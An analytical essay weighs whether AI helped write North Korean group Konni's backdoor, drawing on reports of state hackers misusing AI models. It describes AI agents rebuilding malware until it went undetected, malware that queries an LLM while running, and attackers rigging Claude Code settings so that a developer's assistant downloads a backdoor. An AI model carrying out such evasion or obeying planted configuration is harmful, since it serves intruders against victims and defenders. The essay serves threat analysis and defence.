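If a model helped write Konni's backdoor, as the comments in the code suggest, a state-linked group used AI to produce an ordinary tool. Konni delivered it much as before, using a shortcut in an archive and a chain of small scripts, and Check Point Research concluded that these steps matched the group's earlier practice. Check Point did not credit AI with any new technique. It wrote on its blog that AI brings "faster iteration, easier customization, and greater flexibility".

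Those are claims about uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judges uplift by speed, scale and depth in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Check Point's researchers measured none of these for Konni. They wrote only that the AI-assisted tools suggest "an effort to accelerate development and standardize code", which is a guess at Konni's purpose. A competent programmer could have written this backdoor unaided, so AI most likely just saved Konni some time.

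The blog warns that AI-assisted malware changes quickly and evades signature-based detection. The researchers could test this with VirusTotal, which shows how many antivirus programs flag each file, but they published no detection rates. Encryption and obfuscation hide the backdoor from such programs, and the obfuscation was already present in October 2025.

The samples don't show rapid change either. They all share a UUID, which the backdoor includes in the name of the marker that stops a second copy from running. Security software that watches running programs could look for that name. Anyone using a model to produce a new version for each victim could easily have changed the name.

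### Other North Korean cases

The closest parallel is a set of attacks by Kimsuky, which some researchers treat as Konni's parent group. *Inside Kimsuky's Abuse of Legitimate Remote Control Tools Across Northeast Asia*, published in August 2026 by the South Korean security company Enki White Hat, describes attacks on South Korean and Japanese targets. The attackers emailed links to malicious shortcuts, set up scheduled tasks, ran PowerShell scripts and installed ordinary remote-control programs. They also used a browser extension that copies the victim's Gmail messages. The extension's code was full of detailed Korean comments, emoji and debug strings, which are messages programmers add to follow what a program is doing.

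This evidence comes from the code, as in the Konni case, and has the same weakness. A Korean-speaking programmer would also write comments in Korean, so the emoji are probably better evidence of AI use. In both cases, AI apparently supplied one component of an otherwise conventional attack. But if Konni is a branch of Kimsuky, the two cases may reflect the habits of one organisation.

Provider evidence comes from an AI company's own records. The company can see the prompts, so it doesn't have to infer from a program's style that somebody used a model. But it still has to work out who was behind the account, and it often can't see what that person did with the answers.

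Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) contains two North Korean cases, but only one involves the use of AI. In the other, hackers from a campaign called Contagious Interview, which infects software developers through fake job offers, created four Claude accounts in October 2024. Anthropic's automated systems banned two immediately, and the hackers abandoned the others without sending a prompt. Anthropic guessed from the campaign's past behaviour that the hackers might have wanted things such as better malware and more convincing lures.

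The other case concerns North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities to earn money for the state. They used Claude to invent careers, prepare for interviews and do the work. About 61% of their activity was frontend development, the part of a website or app that users see, and roughly 80% of their use was consistent with holding a job. Anthropic concluded that they depended completely on the model. It could have overestimated this, because its records include only what the workers asked Claude, not the work they did alone. Still, the questions were very basic, and the workers apparently kept engineering jobs they couldn't have done without help. This is the clearest North Korean example of uplift, though it is employment fraud, not hacking.

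Google has published the most about North Korean hackers' prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes two groups that used Google's Gemini models. UNC1069, which steals cryptocurrency, researched where wallet programs keep their data, tried to obtain code for stealing cryptocurrency, and generated excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings. UNC4899 worked on code and researched exploits, which use software flaws to break into systems. Google disabled both groups' accounts.

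The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 reported that UNC2970, whose members pose as recruiters, used Gemini to look up defence and security companies, technical jobs and salaries. Google acknowledged that such research is hard to distinguish from ordinary professional research. The May 2026 edition reported that APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to study known software flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google's analysts thought that managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI. If they are right, AI let APT45 work at a scale it could not otherwise have managed, which is a much larger benefit than anything seen in the Konni case.

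Investigators who respond to break-ins provide another kind of evidence, because they can see what happened to the victim and an AI company usually can't. Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business, examined an intrusion at a financial technology company and attributed it to UNC1069. The attackers used a hijacked Telegram account, a fake Zoom meeting and seven families of malware. They also reportedly showed the victim an AI-generated video. Google Cloud's use of the word "reported" suggests that the investigators relied on somebody's account of the video.

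Genians found signs that Kimsuky had gone further than renting a model and had set up local LLMs with Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, programs that run a model on the user's own computer. Paubox's *North Korean group builds local AI tooling for phishing*, which summarises press coverage of the research, adds that Kimsuky was experimenting with Cursor, an AI coding assistant, and with letting a model search a private collection of documents before it answers. Genians judged that the group was still building up the technology and skills to use AI throughout its attacks, so the finding is better evidence of preparation than of results.

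Microsoft and OpenAI have also reported on North Korean users. In *THE OFFLINE TURN*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer cyberwarrior76 compared thirty months of their disclosures with those of Google, Anthropic, Genians and two other companies. The writer found that in every company's disclosures, AI had made North Korean operations faster, more numerous and more polished, and had let less skilled people take part, but had not given the operators a capability they could not otherwise get. APT45's mass testing of exploits comes closest to an exception.

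### When AI takes part in the attack

Konni's backdoor runs like any other script. An AI model may have helped write it, but Check Point doesn't describe any use of AI after the backdoor reached a victim's computer. Some other hackers have used AI during the attack itself.

In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russian state group APT28 was using against Ukraine. While running, it requests commands from an LLM, then uses them to collect documents and details of the computer. Google called it the first malware it had seen query an LLM in a live operation. The code is conclusive evidence of AI use, regardless of the style of its comments, because it contains the requests to the model and can't work without the replies.

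A Russian espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 relied on AI much more heavily. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group. The hackers used AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps without waiting for instructions, to check whether security products were detecting their malware. When a product detected the malware, the agents altered and rebuilt it until it went undetected, then put the new version in place for the next attack. Other automated processes registered web domains, sent phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins. The human operator mainly stepped in to adjust these processes.

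Anthropic counted more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The hackers took email from at least eight organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

Check Point's blog warned about this kind of malware, but Anthropic has much better evidence of it. Anthropic could see the rebuilding process in its own records, whereas Check Point had several samples of a backdoor that barely changed. Anthropic doesn't give figures for how long a rebuild took, and says only that attackers can "at least in theory" now outpace defenders who write new detections. Anthropic's point applies mainly to signature-based detection, since rebuilding a file does less to hide what the malware does when it runs.

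Anthropic's Chinese case, GTG-10007, involved what it calls agent swarms. A lead agent split the work of studying a target, or exploring a network after a break-in, among many other agents working at the same time. One process searched network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Another used thirteen agents to collect public military and government material on a schedule. The group targeted about fifty organisations and obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

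It is less clear whether this was a state operation. Anthropic describes it as espionage and says the collection matched state intelligence priorities, but it identified two of the operators as undergraduates in Hunan province and named no agency behind them. It also found that all of the operators' hands-on intrusions targeted victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence team. They may have been contractors, or students building a portfolio. The case is good evidence of what a small group can do with AI, but weaker evidence of how the Chinese state uses it.

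North Korean hackers have also used victims' own AI tools to attack them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers attacks on cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) recounts how the hackers posed as recruiters, using AI-generated profile photos, and sent their targets to fake meeting pages, where they persuaded them to run a supposed diagnostic script. Once inside a company, the hackers changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in the company's shared code. Any developer who then opened that code with the assistant automatically downloaded a backdoor.

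In that last step, the hackers exploited a programming assistant that follows a settings file and developers who trust their colleagues' files. The model's intelligence played no part. Many older programming tools have the same weakness, and AI adds a new, widely used program that hackers can abuse.

EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) describes the group's link to North Korea as suspected. According to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026), the group is UNC1069, which Google now calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE and which was asking Gemini for excuses in Spanish a year earlier. It is therefore one of the few North Korean groups whose use of AI outsiders can follow over time. In that year, it moved from asking a chatbot for help to planting malware through its victims' AI assistants. Konni's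 campaign against developers had similar targets, but one observed case isn't enough to tell whether Konni is changing in the same way.

### How common is AI malware-writing?

The largest published count, in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The paper sorts each account's activity using MITRE's catalogue of techniques. Of these accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, and 64.7% had used it to hide or obfuscate files. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

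By this measure, Konni's apparent use of AI is the most ordinary kind of misuse. Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, as attackers turned from building tools towards using AI inside networks they had already entered. The researchers conceded that better detection may explain part of the rise.

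The figures don't show how often states write malware with AI. Anthropic selected these accounts from a larger set of banned ones because it knew enough about them to classify their techniques, so attackers who revealed little are missing. The figures also exclude anyone who used another company's model or whom Anthropic never caught. The researchers anonymised the data, so readers can't separate state hackers from criminals. The 67% is the share of known abusers who made malware with Claude, not the share of all malware made with AI, so it can't serve as the prior probability that a model wrote Konni's backdoor.

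### What AI companies can and cannot see

Besides closing accounts, AI companies can sometimes find details of an attack in their records. An Iranian state group, TEMP.Zagros, asked Gemini for help with a script that still contained the group's command server address and encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the group's campaign. Anthropic says it shares its findings with authorities and other companies and uses them to improve its detection.

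A ban may still do little to hinder the attackers. After Anthropic banned the Contagious Interview hackers, they developed new malware and compromised more than 140 victims, by outside researchers' count. Nobody knows whether the hackers would have done better with Claude.

Hackers can also use somebody else's account. Anthropic describes an active trade in stolen API keys, which let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. The thief's requests appear to come from the legitimate customer. One politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Banning such an account also cuts off the victim, and the thief can switch to another stolen key.

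Each company also sees only the use of its own models. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes a campaign that used an American company's tool and a Chinese company's model together against government and financial systems in four countries. Researchers discovered the campaign because the hackers had left a server folder open, the same kind of mistake that exposed VoidLink's developer.

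Google Threat Intelligence Group faced this limit too when it reported in May 2026 that criminals had probably used AI to find a previously unknown flaw and write an exploit for it. The analysts did not believe that the criminals had used Gemini, so they had to rely on evidence in the code, much as Check Point did. The textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score gave them high confidence that a model was involved, but they could not say what the criminals had asked it.

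When attackers run a model on their own machine, no provider can see their prompts or ban their account. Google Cloud concedes that there are "no direct mitigations" to stop attackers from developing their own AI tools. Kimsuky's local models are therefore important even if the group has achieved little with them so far. If other groups follow, provider reports will increasingly cover only the hackers who still use commercial services, and a fall in reported cases could mean that state hackers have switched to their own models.

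Models that can run locally on ordinary hardware are generally weaker than the best commercial ones, but that would hardly matter for a tool like Konni's. Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues got small models to write working PowerShell malware, so the absence of any published record of a Konni account with an AI company is only weak evidence against AI authorship.

Defenders can avoid part of the problem by using behaviour-based detection, which Genians recommends against Kimsuky's malicious shortcuts and PowerShell. The same approach would work against Konni's backdoor, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

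### A real change or a common tool?

Google and Anthropic now describe a real change. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a short post of 16 November, carries the heading "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived", though it also promotes the company's security products. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* quotes Google's analysts as saying in September that attackers had moved beyond simple prompting. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case in which attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords and other credentials in under six hours.

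Anthropic argues that AI has removed much of the advantage in labour and tools that state services had over individuals, and that the sophistication of an attack therefore no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. If so, analysts will have to rely less on judgements of skill and even more on evidence such as the reused scripts and shortcut files that tie the January campaign to Konni.

Many of the same reports also support the view that hackers now use AI routinely. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told ITPro that one can now assume all hackers use AI in some way. In May 2026 his colleagues wrote that hackers' most common use of LLMs "mirrors that of standard users", who use them for research and everyday technical problems. They had earlier compared AI's value to skilled attackers with that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made hacking toolkits that long predate LLMs. Anthropic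 also found no techniques new to defenders in its September cases.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a change. Anthropic says the methods are familiar but attacks now take fewer resources, so a few people can attack dozens of organisations at once. That is a serious change even if every step is old. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen state hackers gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI, but the Russian operation and the attacks through Claude Code came to light later that year, so the February judgement can't show how significant they are.

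Konni's backdoor fits the routine view better. Programmers around the world were using AI to write and tidy scripts by the winter of 2025–26, so North Korea's probably were too. The case would support the stronger view if researchers found Konni rebuilding the backdoor whenever an antivirus program detected it, or attacking many more people than before with the same staff.
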